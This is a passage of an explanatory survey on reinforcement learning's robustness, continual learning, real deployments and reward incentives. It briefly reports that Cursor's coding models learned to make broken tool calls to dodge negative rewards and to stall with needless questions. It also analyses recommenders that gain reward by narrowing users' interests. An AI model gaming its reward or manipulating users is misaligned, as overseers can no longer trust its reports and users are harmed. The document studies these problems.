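In this case, a small change to the training levels helped. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of them, the agents went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. But in a maze game where agents trained with the cheese near the top right corner, they kept heading for the corner unless the cheese could appear in quite a large area during training.

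The original training levels already varied in layout, obstacles and appearance, but the coin was always at the end of the level. The designer has to work out beforehand what else needs to vary, which is easy in a game with a coin and much harder in an office or a hospital.

### Opponents who look for weaknesses

A generator produces new levels without regard to how well the agent plays, but an opponent trying to beat the agent can search for the rare situations in which it plays badly.

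KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of it. The adversary learned to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group and then capture the ring, apparently without KataGo detecting the danger. The adversary can win even when KataGo examines up to 10 million positions per move, and one of the researchers learned to win with the same strategy. The weakness survived an enormous amount of training because KataGo learned by playing against itself, and nothing in self-play led it to try such a strange plan.

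Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already begun, was to start a small share of the practice games from positions with such rings. The updated program never lost to the original adversary, but it did lose to new ones that Tseng and colleagues trained against it. One beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games with a different trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason. Training that adversary took 6% as much computing as training KataGo. The developer then added examples of new attacks to the training, but another adversary beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games with a larger ring, even though KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

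For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the latest KataGo, for nine rounds. The final version beat the earlier adversaries almost every time. A new adversary, which had not trained against any of the intermediate versions, again used a ring and beat the final version in 81% of games at 512 positions per move, after less than 5% as much training. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another, but adversaries beat that with rings as well.

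The defences helped somewhat. The original adversary had won 97% of its games against the undefended program, and the defended versions were harder to beat when they searched more deeply. But each defended program mostly learned to handle the rings it had already met, whereas human amateurs learn to handle rings of any size or shape from a short explanation. These results go up to 2024, so later versions of KataGo may do better.

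Go also favours the defender, because the rules limit what an attacker can do and the program's average play is far above any human's. But the attacker had one advantage, which was that it could query KataGo's network as often as needed. A company that keeps its agent's policy private and limits how often outsiders can use it would be harder to attack this way. Probably nobody would attack an agent that controls office heating, so the other kinds of change matter more to its owner.

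### Training for a range of environments

The usual way to deal with an imperfect simulator is domain randomisation. At the start of each practice episode, the simulator draws new values for things the designer is unsure about, such as friction, the weight of a robot's arm, the delay of a valve or the lighting in a camera image. The agent has to find a policy that works across all these versions. Designers hope that reality will resemble one more version, so that moving from the simulator to the real world would be something like moving to a new CoinRun level.

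If $\xi$ stands for the drawn values and $J(\pi,\xi)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns with them, domain randomisation looks for the policy with the highest average:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,[\,J(\pi,\xi)\,]$$

A robust MDP replaces the average with the worst case. The designer states a set $\mathcal{U}$ of possible dynamics, and the agent looks for the policy whose result is best under the least favourable member of the set:

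$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\ J(\pi,P)$$

The two methods can lead to different choices, as an invented example shows. Suppose a building is either normal or leaky, and a designer must choose between two controllers. The first is tuned for normal buildings and scores −10 a day in them but −40 in leaky ones. The second heats earlier and scores −16 in normal buildings and −20 in leaky ones. If nine buildings in ten are normal, the first controller averages −13 and the second −16.4, so a designer using domain randomisation would choose the first. A designer using the robust objective would choose the second, because its worst result is −20 rather than −40. That protection lowers the average by 3.4 points a day. If half the buildings were leaky, the averages would be −25 and −18, and both methods would favour the second controller.

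Neither calculation covers a building whose sensors have failed, because the designer's set didn't include one. A designer could enlarge the set, but the controller would then have to guard against increasingly unlikely disasters, and its ordinary performance would usually suffer. The standard formulation makes the controller even more cautious, because it assumes the worst dynamics separately for each state and action to keep the problem solvable. The controller may therefore prepare for a combination of faults that no single building would have.

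A policy with memory can reduce the compromise. If it can detect from the first few hours that a building is leaky, it can heat early there and later in other buildings, and so perform well in both cases. This works for changes the agent practised identifying. Designers can also narrow the range by measuring the real system and adjusting the simulator to match, which engineers call system identification.

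In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) took simulated robots that two leading algorithms could control well and added features of real systems, including delays, noise and limited data. When they combined several of these difficulties, both algorithms failed quickly, even though each difficulty was mild. Neither algorithm had been specially prepared for such conditions, so the result shows how much preparation would have to achieve, but not whether it can.

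### Why agents don't simply keep learning

All of these methods finish before the agent starts work. An agent that kept learning in the building could in principle adapt to any changes there, including ones the designer never imagined, but this is difficult for several reasons.

One problem is catastrophic forgetting. Because a network's estimates share the same weights, learning about one situation can overwrite what it learned about another. A heating agent that keeps learning all summer makes thousands of updates on warm days, and by October its estimates for cold mornings may be badly off. Replaying stored winter data during the summer helps. But if the owner replaced the boiler in July, some of those data describe how the building behaved with the old one, and the agent can't easily identify which data are out of date.

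A network can also lose plasticity, so that it has trouble learning about the new situation. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed this in *Nature* in 2024 by training a network on one task after another, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy was 89% on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a much simpler linear model. The later tasks weren't harder, so the network had become worse at learning. They also found the problem in a simulated walking robot when the friction of the floor kept changing.

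Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the decline by continually resetting a few of the network's least useful units to random values. BBF's periodic resets have a similar purpose but are more drastic and rely on retraining the agent from stored experience. A temporary drop in performance after a reset does no harm in an Atari game, but in an occupied building, engineers would need to train a reset copy of the agent separately and install it once its performance had recovered.

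The agent also needs to explore. Suppose a new boiler heats the office in one hour instead of two. An agent that always starts it at six will keep finding a warm building at eight and may never discover that starting at seven would be enough. To notice that an action has become better, the agent has to keep trying it occasionally for as long as the environment might change. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that agents on real systems have to explore cautiously, so the data they collect cover very little of what could happen. Feedback may also take hours in industry and months in healthcare, and by then the environment may have changed again.

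Finally, a policy that keeps changing is hard to validate. To be 95% confident that a controller makes a serious mistake in fewer than one decision in 1,000, a tester needs to see about 3,000 consecutive decisions without a serious mistake, assuming the decisions are independent. At one decision every 15 minutes, this takes 31 days. If the agent updates itself every night, the test covers 31 different controllers, and the result doesn't strictly apply to any of them. Testing in a simulator would be faster, but the simulator may no longer match the building.

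### The argument over frozen policies

In a 2026 position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Behdin and colleagues nevertheless argue that many deployed agents should never stop learning. Their claim covers what they call measurable deployment, in which the agent is too limited to find the best policy in advance but still receives a trustworthy reward after release. They exclude tasks such as checkers, which researchers have solved completely, because further learning can't improve a perfect program.

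The world won't stay as it was in training, for four reasons. First, the agent's own actions change what it will meet later. Second, outside causes such as seasons, wear and market shifts change the dynamics. Third, goals change, for instance when a regulator introduces a new rule or an owner starts to care more about energy than comfort. Fourth, new situations keep arising because the world is far more complex than any agent in it. The last two go beyond a change in dynamics. For example, a robust MDP with a fixed reward offers no protection when the owner's goals change.

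Their argument relies on a definition by David Abel and colleagues, under which a problem calls for continual learning if the best agents for it never stop learning. If an agent can't reach the optimal policy and keeps receiving rewards, it gives up possible improvements when it stops learning. This holds for the best possible learner, but it may not hold for the learners that engineers can build, because these may forget, lose plasticity or explore badly. Behdin and colleagues treat such difficulties as properties of the solutions, not of the problem. That is fair as a matter of definition, but a company has to use one of the existing solutions.

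They support the argument with an experiment on a pendulum that rusts. The agent has to swing a hinged rod upright and keep it there by applying a torque, while friction slows the rod at a rate of $b$ times its current speed. The coefficient $b$ rises faster and faster over 250,000 steps, without resets. One agent learns throughout. The researchers save a copy of its policy every 30,000 steps and run the copies without further learning.

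With ordinary friction, the later copies did as well as the agent that kept learning. With rust, they got worse, because they had learned at low friction and didn't apply the larger torques the stiff joint required. The agent that kept learning stayed close to the best possible performance. The pattern held on average over 30 runs, though individual runs varied.

This shows that a frozen policy can fail under steady wear, but the test favoured the learner in two respects. First, its value function was a weighted sum of fixed features, which is much less prone to forgetting and loss of plasticity than a deep network. Second, the frozen copies had trained only at the friction levels present before they were frozen. An engineer who expected rust would have trained a policy on a range of frictions, but the experiment did not include one for comparison. Behdin and colleagues note that better tuning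 of the learning rate might narrow the gap.

Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is a form of adaptation. Their main objection to relying on it is that people decide when it happens, so performance falls until someone notices and jumps back up after each update.

How much this costs depends on how fast the environment drifts. Suppose the monthly loss from an outdated heating policy grows by $d$ euros each month, and retraining costs $c$ euros and removes the loss completely. If the owner retrains every $T$ months, the average monthly cost is

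$$\frac{dT}{2}+\frac{c}{T}$$

which is lowest at $T=\sqrt{2c/d}$. With $d = 20$ and $c = 1{,}000$, the owner should retrain every ten months, at an average cost of 200 euros a month. Continual learning is worth having only if its exploration, monitoring and occasional mistakes cost less than that. If the drift were a hundred times faster, retraining would be due every month and would cost 2,000 euros a month, and continual learning would look much more attractive. The formula assumes a gradual drift. After a sudden change, such as a new boiler, a fixed schedule could leave the building badly controlled for months, so the owner would want to retrain at once.

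People also have to be involved when the change affects the problem itself. Gazi and colleagues note that in digital health the variables can change within a few years, for example when phones acquire new sensors. An agent can't use a reading that its designers never gave it as an input, however long it learns. Gazi and colleagues propose repeated cycles in which the agent learns while in use, and people analyse the data and revise the design between deployments. This keeps human judgement in the process without freezing the policy during deployment.

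An agent can still change its behaviour when its parameters are frozen. GPT-6 Astra, for example, adapted to unfamiliar games through its context alone. Behdin and colleagues accept that learning from context could count as continual learning, but consider it an open question whether a limited context can support exploration and credit assignment over a long deployment. A context may hold a few hundred moves in a game but might not hold several years of a building's history.

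The other main reply is that fixed policies are easier to test. An engineer can run a frozen policy through thousands of cases, list the ones where it fails, and know that the same software will be running tomorrow. Behdin and colleagues answer that this safety is partly an illusion, because the test conditions go out of date. They recommend monitoring the policy constantly, keeping a fallback policy ready, and deliberately changing conditions during development to see how the agent copes.

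Behdin and colleagues are right that a test result can become outdated when the environment changes, but if the policy keeps learning, its own changes can make the result outdated too. If an office thermometer sticks at 21 °C, a frozen policy will keep doing whatever it does at 21 °C, which may leave people cold. A learning agent will find that turning off the heating saves fuel and brings no comfort penalty, so it will learn to leave the heating off. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that a degraded sensor can corrupt the learning signal, but their argument assumes that the reward is reliable.

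The case for continual learning is therefore strongest where the environment changes quickly, feedback is plentiful and reliable, and a bad decision does little harm. Cursor Tab's code suggestions fit well. An office boiler's conditions change slowly, it gets little feedback, and people depend on it. Its owner would probably do better with a frozen policy, trained for a range of conditions and replaced when its performance starts to decline.

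## Where reinforcement learning is deployed and what keeps it out elsewhere

The common claim that instability, brittleness and the need for experience keep reinforcement learning out of most deployments usually rests on indirect evidence. Checking the word "most" would require asking a large sample of organisations whether they had considered the method and why they had turned it down. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues write that uptake in real problems has been much slower than progress in simulators, but their list of causes comes from their own experience and that of collaborators. Behdin and colleagues count papers that mention continual reinforcement learning, which measures academic interest. Wang and Hong also count studies, and report that 11% of those on buildings included a real test, but a researcher may stay in simulation simply because nobody offered a building.

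None of these figures justifies saying "most". Individual cases can at least show when reinforcement learning works, though companies publicise their successes more readily than the projects they abandon.

### Lyft's drivers

Every few seconds, Lyft collects the waiting riders and the free drivers and pairs them by solving an optimisation problem. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe it as choosing the pairs with the highest total weight:

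$$\max_a \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,a_{ij}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is 1 if rider $i$ gets driver $j$ and 0 otherwise, and each rider or driver can be in at most one pair. The weight $w_{ij}$ measures how good the match is. A weight based only on pickup time would ignore where the trip leaves the driver. Reinforcement learning improves the weights by estimating what a driver can expect to earn later from each place and time.

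In an invented example, one trip pays 15 dollars and ends in a quiet suburb, where the driver can expect to earn 5 dollars more over the next hour. A second trip pays 12 dollars and ends at an airport that is short of drivers, where the driver can expect to earn 14 dollars more in the same time. With later earnings included, the trips are worth 20 and 26 dollars, so the airport trip is better. If too many drivers then go to the airport, their earnings there will fall, and later updates will lower the airport's value.

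Lyft treats each driver as an agent, because treating the whole city as one agent would create an unmanageable number of possible actions. All the drivers share one model. The system assumes that a driver who takes a trip ends up exactly at its destination, so it doesn't have to learn the transitions. A conventional optimiser still makes the final matches and guarantees that no driver gets two riders.

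Lyft tested the system for weeks in most of its markets by switching between the old and new algorithms and comparing the periods. Running both at once in one city would have given misleading results, because both would have drawn on the same drivers. Azagirre and colleagues report millions of additional rides a year and more than $30 million in added annual revenue. These are Lyft's own figures, and nearly all the paper's contributors worked there. Lyft makes hundreds of millions of matches a year, so the gain is at most about 15 cents per match, and the project is worthwhile because of that volume.

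The project began during the COVID-19 pandemic, when demand and the supply of drivers changed abruptly and old data became a poor guide. Earlier ride-hailing systems had trained on historical data and then run for a long time before retraining. Azagirre and colleagues name two major challenges that are not among the three obstacles, which are trust in an algorithm that changes itself and handling thousands of requests a minute.

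### Cursor's suggestions

Cursor Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

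so the model should show a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The reward that Cursor actually uses also takes account of the length of the suggestion and of possible jumps to other places in the code.

Cursor's method is on-policy, and at 400 million requests a day, each cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours supplies new data from 25 to 33 million requests. According to Cursor, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions per request hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The improvement was that programmers saw fewer suggestions they didn't want. The acceptance rate doesn't measure whether they also wrote better code.

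Reinforcement learning needs a lot of experience, but Lyft and Cursor can use it to learn from their customers because they collect enough feedback and most of their mistakes do little harm.

### Policies trained before use

Stratospheric balloons have no engines, so they steer by rising or sinking into winds that blow in different directions. In 2020, Marc Bellemare and colleagues reported that a policy trained in simulation kept Loon's internet balloons near their stations better than the company's previous algorithm did, in tests that included a 39-day controlled experiment over the Pacific. The policy went out of use soon afterwards, when Google's parent company closed Loon because the business wasn't viable.

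A tokamak is a machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, an extremely hot gas, in place. Jonas Degrave and colleagues trained policies in a physics simulator and used them in 2022 to control the magnets of a tokamak in Switzerland. Each experiment lasted only seconds, so the machine's behavior had little time to drift from the simulator's. Behdin and colleagues note that the policies stayed fixed during use, both on the tokamak and on the balloons.

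Data-centre cooling is a less clear-cut example of deployed reinforcement learning. By Google's own figures, announced in 2016, machine learning from its subsidiary DeepMind cut its cooling bill by 40%. The system relied heavily on networks trained on logged sensor readings to predict energy use. Choosing the settings with the best prediction resembles model-based reinforcement learning, but the prediction itself is supervised learning.

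Training language models is probably the application of reinforcement learning that reaches the most people. Failed attempts at mathematics and programming problems harm nobody, and the training problems are much closer to the real task than a simulated boiler is to a real one. Cursor updates its model several times a day, while most other providers, according to Jain, train on static data sets or with paid labellers and release a new model every few months.

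### A trial with 140 decisions per person

Health apps have far less data. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the plan for Oralytics, a study in which an agent decides twice a day whether to send a message encouraging someone to brush their teeth. The reward is the number of seconds the person then spends brushing. The agent makes 140 decisions for each participant over ten weeks, and the algorithm updates once a week.

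Messages usually have small effects, and many other things influence how long people brush. Suppose a message adds 5 seconds on average, and brushing times vary with a standard deviation of 60 seconds. The formula for comparing two averages gives

$$16\left(\frac{60}{5}\right)^2 = 2{,}304$$

brushing sessions with a message and as many without, or the complete records of about 33 people. The agent can learn whether messages work on average if it combines data from many participants, but it can't learn much about one person from that person alone.

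The researchers also couldn't adjust the algorithm halfway through, because a registered clinical trial has to follow its protocol. A poor design would have stayed in place until the end. They had earlier brushing data but none from people receiving messages, so they asked experts what effects the messages could plausibly have and tested candidate algorithms in several simulated populations. They also considered the engineering budget, because a simple algorithm is easier to test and monitor than a sophisticated one. Gazi and colleagues call the results of recent health trials promising but say that limited interaction and differences between people have held back wider use.

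These cases differ in more than the amount of data:

| Case | Main source of experience | Cost of a bad decision | Change in the setting | Learning in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft | Live trips | Longer wait or lost ride | Fast, sometimes abrupt | Yes |
| Cursor Tab | Live suggestions | Brief distraction | Steady, as code and users change | New version every few hours |
| Data-centre cooling | Logs of the site | Risk of overheated servers | Mostly slow | Retraining on new logs |
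| Balloons | Simulator | Balloon leaves its area | Winds vary, physics doesn't | No |
| Tokamak | Simulator | Failed experiment | Little within seconds | No |
| Tooth-brushing messages | Participants | Annoyance, possibly quitting | Over weeks | Weekly |
| Language models | Generated answers | None until release | Over months | Usually not |

Whether reinforcement learning can work depends on more than one column. Lyft can cope with fast change because mistakes do little harm and feedback is plentiful. The tokamak controller could make hardly any mistakes in use, but a good simulator was available. An office heating system lacks plentiful feedback and often a good simulator.

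### Nine challenges, and the five that better learning leaves

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues listed nine challenges that hold back real-world use. Some of them belong to the three obstacles, at least partly:

| Challenge | Related obstacle |
|---|---|
| Learning on the live system from few samples | Sample complexity |
| Delays in sensors, actions or rewards | None |
| Many inputs and possible actions | Sample complexity, in part |
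| Limits the agent must not break | None |
| Hidden information and changing conditions | Brittleness, in part |
| Several goals, or a poorly specified reward | None |
| Choosing an action fast enough | None |
| Learning only from logs | Sample complexity and instability |
| Explaining the policy to operators | None |

The two groups overlap somewhat. Delays, for instance, also make credit assignment harder, so an agent needs more experience. But five of the nine would remain even if an agent learned quickly and reliably and could apply what it learned to new conditions.

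Safety limits show why. A data-centre operator might want to keep a room below 27 °C at all times. If the designer puts this into the reward as a penalty of 5 and the agent can save 8 by letting the room get warmer, the best policy breaks the limit, and a more efficient learner will find that policy sooner. A constrained MDP keeps the two apart. It maximises reward among the policies whose expected total of violations stays below a stated level:

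$$\max_\pi R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi)\le c$$

Somebody still has to state the limits. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that operators often take them for granted and never write them down, and that logs contain few violations to learn from. Engineers can add a separate safety system that overrides the agent, but an agent trained without the limits may learn to depend on that system.

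Poorly specified rewards can produce bad behaviour even where learning works well. Cursor retrains Composer, its coding agent, on live use and releases a new version every five hours. According to the developer news site daily.dev, which summarises Cursor's account, some models learned to make broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards, and others put off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues measured the challenges on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking with a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid body. They trained two leading algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, on each task for 30,000 episodes with five random seeds.

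Most of the difficulties did limited damage when they were mild and came one at a time. The agents coped with irrelevant extra inputs on three of the tasks, although they learned a little more slowly. Except on the humanoid, rewards could arrive dozens of steps late without hurting performance much. Late observations and actions did more harm. Policies often failed completely when the body or its surroundings changed after training, such as when a pole was longer or the friction was different.

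The researchers then combined mild versions that had each left performance close to its best. Observations and actions were three steps late and rewards ten. Each sensor had a 1% chance of sticking and a 1% chance of dropping out for a step. They also added slight noise, ten irrelevant inputs and small changes to the body or surroundings. D4PG's average scores, out of 1,000, were:

| Task | No added difficulty | Mild | Medium | Hard |
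|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Two-legged walker | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Four-legged walker | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Humanoid | 934 | 103 | 1 | 1 |

The mild combination therefore reduced D4PG's score by between 21% and 89%. DMPO did worse in every task, and its humanoid score fell from 788 to about 1.

The delays help explain why the combination is so hard. If observations and actions are each three steps late, an action takes effect six steps after the situation the agent observed, and six earlier commands will have changed that situation in the meantime. The latest observation is therefore not a complete state, and the problem isn't an MDP unless the designer adds those six commands to the input. More training can't make up for the missing information. For the humanoid, which has 21 numbers per action, adding the commands means 126 extra inputs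 on top of the original 67.

Learning from logs was hard too. The researchers logged policies that performed at about 75% of the best level, with no difficulties added to the tasks. An offline version of D4PG learned none of the four tasks from these logs. A method designed for fixed logs reached a decent level on the two-legged and four-legged walkers but not on the other two tasks.

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Paduraru, Mankowitz and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of this work, claims that an approach that solved all nine challenges would be readily deployable in many real problems. That's plausible, but the experiments can't confirm it. Two algorithms not adapted to the challenges struggled in four simulators, and no experiment tested explanation, the ninth challenge.

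### A factory's heating network

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) examines a real deployment at a research factory run by the Technical University of Darmstadt. The factory's energy system has two gas engines that produce both heat and electricity, a boiler, and a heat store that the controller can charge or discharge. A good controller would run the engines when electricity is expensive and store the heat for later.

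The agent trained in a simulator that the team had adjusted to match measurements from the site. In a two-day check, the simulator's totals were off by 6% for electrical energy and 5% for gas. The team then compared the agent with the factory's rule-based controller over 90 simulated days and three real ones.

| Measure | Rules, simulated | Agent, simulated | Rules, on site | Agent, on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
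| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| CO₂ (grams per kWh) | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |

In simulation, the agent cut costs by 18% and kept slightly closer to the target temperature. On site, it cost slightly more than the rule-based controller and missed the target by more than three times as much. The on-site test lasted only three days, and the two controllers started from different conditions, so the small cost difference could be due to chance.

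Even in simulation, the agent didn't do what would have made it most valuable. It kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging, never used the second engine, and failed to take advantage of changing electricity prices. Lademann and colleagues attribute this mainly to how the team had formulated the problem:

- **The state left out forecasts.** The agent received current prices and demand but no forecast of either, so it had little basis for deciding when to store heat.
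- **The reward mixed money with other goals.** The designers had to decide how many cents a missed temperature or an extra engine start was worth. They used the rule-based controller as a guide, but the resulting weights may not have encouraged long-term savings.
- **Later savings counted for too little.** The agent decided every three minutes, or 480 times a day. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a euro saved twelve hours later would count as only 9 cents ($0.99^{240}$). An effective horizon of a full day requires a factor of about 0.998.

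The choice of actions involved a similar trade-off. The team gave each of the four machines three options, for 81 combinations in total, instead of letting the agent choose exact temperatures. This made operation more stable but may have excluded the best policy. Operators might also distrust an agent that constantly switches the heat store when the rules they know don't.

A better learning algorithm wouldn't have added forecasts to the state or corrected the weights. But the formulation was the same in simulation and on site, so it doesn't explain why the agent did worse on site. That loss looks more like brittleness, since a policy that suited the simulator didn't suit the actual pipes and storage tanks. The formulation therefore limited the agent's potential gains, and poor transfer then eliminated most of the gains it had made.

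### When a simpler method is enough

A simpler explanation for the slow uptake is that most organisations already have something that works. On site, the factory's existing rules kept the heat supply closer to its target than the agent did. In the simulated office that Manjavacas and colleagues studied, a seasonal thermostat rule outperformed three leading algorithms. Such rules contain years of engineering knowledge, and an operator can read them.

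Where rules fall short, classical control is often the next option. Model predictive control, for example, uses a model of the plant to plan the next few hours, carries out the first step and then plans again with new measurements. It can directly handle forecasts and temperature limits. The Darmstadt project's published data, *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System*, include runs of this method on the same heating network. Model predictive control needs a model of the plant, but so did the agent, which learned in a simulator. Reinforcement learning has a clearer advantage when the simulator is too slow or complicated to plan with during operation, because a trained policy can choose an action almost instantly.

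Supervised learning is enough for some tasks that look like reinforcement learning problems. GitHub Copilot, a rival of Cursor Tab, once used a small statistical model with 11 inputs to score suggestions, and hid any that scored below 15%. Jain calls this approach viable but says Cursor wanted something more general that reused what its larger model had learned about code. Cursor compared its new model with its own previous one, so the published gains don't show how much better the new model is than such a filter.

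Contextual bandits cover many of the remaining cases. The simplified version of Cursor's problem is a bandit, because each suggestion produces its reward immediately and the objective leaves out its effect on later ones. Trella and colleagues describe bandits as among the simplest and most widely used algorithms for digital interventions. But if today's message makes people ignore next week's, a method with a longer horizon may be worth the extra data it needs.

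Full reinforcement learning has to earn back its additional cost. If an office spends 20,000 euros a year on heating under a good rule and an agent cuts that by 10%, the gain is 2,000 euros a year. That wouldn't pay for an engineer to build a simulator, choose the reward weights and monitor the result. Across a thousand offices the gain would be 2 million euros a year, but only if the same agent worked in all of them without much adjustment.

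The simpler explanation overlaps with the three obstacles because brittleness prevents a company from spreading the cost over many buildings, and the need for experience makes each new building expensive. An agent that learned a new office safely in a week could make a saving of 2,000 euros worth pursuing. Such an agent would still be unnecessary for a one-step decision that a small filter handles well, and a factory would still have to give it forecasts and decide how much a cold pipe matters.

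## When reward pays for changing people

A heating agent can't do much about which temperatures office staff find comfortable, so to earn more reward it has to heat the building better. A recommender, which chooses the articles, videos or products each user sees, can also earn more reward by changing its users. If it is rewarded for clicks, it can learn what users like, or it can shift their tastes towards things that get more clicks. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that people with more extreme political views click more predictably, so a recommender could get more clicks by making its users more extreme.

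Incentive-driven behaviour change is a change in behaviour that happens because it increases the reward. The users may change, as in Russell's example, or the system may change its own behaviour when acting differently begins to earn more reward. Cursor's coding agent, for example, learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. The two kinds often occur together, since a recommender has to change what it shows in order to change its users.

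### A recommender with two kinds of content

An invented example with two states shows the problem. A new user has varied interests, and at each step the recommender shows either balanced or provocative content. Balanced content yields an average reward of 0.5 and leaves the user's interests unchanged. Provocative content yields an average of only 0.4, but has a 10% chance each time of permanently narrowing the user's interests. A user with narrow interests is easy to please, so the recommender then receives 0.8 at every later step.

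If the recommender always shows balanced content, its value is $0.5/(1-\gamma)$, which is 5.0 at a discount factor of 0.9. A narrowed user is worth $0.8/(1-0.9)$, or 8. The value $V$ of showing provocative content until the user's interests narrow therefore satisfies

$$V = 0.4 + 0.9\,(0.1\times 8 + 0.9\,V)$$

which gives about 5.9. The same calculation for other discount factors gives:

| Discount factor | Balanced content | Provocative content |
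|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 76 |

The best policy switches at a discount factor of about 0.77. One provocative item costs 0.1 in immediate reward and has a 10% chance of adding 0.3 to every later step. It is worth showing when

$$0.1\times\frac{0.3\,\gamma}{1-\gamma} > 0.1$$

which holds for any $\gamma$ above $1/1.3$. This corresponds to an effective horizon of only a little over four recommendations, so the recommender doesn't have to plan far ahead for narrowing to pay.

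This calculation uses the true probabilities and rewards, and 5.9 is the correct value, so the result doesn't come from a learning error. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that settled on balanced content would be making a mistake, judged by its reward.

In the same example, the system's behavior can change even if nobody changes its code or reward formula. Suppose the reward counts advertising income, and a narrowed user earns only 0.6 a step. At a discount factor of 0.9, the expected later gain from a provocative item is 0.09, less than its cost of 0.1, so balanced content is best. If advertisers start paying more for narrowed users, so that each earns 0.65 a step, the gain rises to 0.135, and a recommender that keeps learning in use would switch to provocative content.

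The incentive also depends on how easily the content changes people. At a discount factor of 0.9 and with the original rewards, provocative content raises the system's expected return only if it has more than a 3.7% chance per step of narrowing the user's interests. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) makes the general point that a system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to do so, while one with little effect on them probably won't.

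A recommender can also change people as a by-product. If provocative content earned an immediate reward of 0.6, an agent with a discount factor of 0 would choose it and narrow the user's interests, even though the later reward of 0.8 would not affect its choice. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a simple model that works similarly. The recommender shows content that matches each user's current opinion because such content gets the most engagement, and the content in turn influences that opinion. Occasional contrary content weakens this feedback loop but reduces engagement. The user's interests may end up equally narrow whether or not later reward influences the recommender, but only a recommender influenced by later reward would give up clicks today to narrow them.

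### Incentives that stay hidden

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learner acts on such an incentive. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by its own outputs. A recommender's inputs can change because individual users develop different interests, or because some kinds of user leave and others stay. A recommender that drives away the users it predicts poorly becomes more accurate without changing anyone's interests.

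The shift can be harmless or even the whole purpose. A system that predicts collisions and warns drivers is meant to make them brake, which makes its predictions false. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) connects the subject to research on performative shift, in which a prediction changes the data it is supposed to predict.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish three things about an incentive:

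- **Present.** The behaviour would raise measured performance, whether or not the learner ever finds it.
- **Revealed.** The learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise the incentive is hidden from it.
- **Pursued.** The learner actually performs the behaviour.

In the two-state example, narrowing the user's interests raises total clicks over a long period, so the incentive is present whatever the discount factor. It is hidden when an agent correctly maximises only the immediate reward, because that agent never acts on it. A discount factor of 0.9 reveals the incentive, but an agent might still fail to pursue it, for example if it gave up on provocative content after three or four poor results and never observed how much a user with narrowed interests clicks.

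Hiding an incentive is often useful, and designers do it all the time. They can do it by setting the discount factor to 0, or by training a recommender on old logs, which its recommendations can't affect. But designers may not know they are relying on this, and could later reveal the incentive by changing the training method for some other reason.

### Changing the training method but not the metric

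Krueger and colleagues built two very simple tests that a learner passes if it ignores an incentive to change its environment. They kept the tests simple because, when a recommender with millions of users fails to exploit such an incentive, it is hard to tell whether the incentive was hidden or the task was too difficult.

One test uses ordinary prediction, without a reward. The learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes 1 at the next step. A learner that does this improves its later accuracy by making the world easier to predict.

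The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. Defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating on the present step but reduces the reward on the next step by 1. Always cooperating therefore earns 0 a step, while always defecting earns −0.5. The discount factor is 0, so the agent should defect. Despite its name, cooperation is the undesirable behaviour here, because, like showing provocative content, it gives up reward now to create a more profitable situation later.

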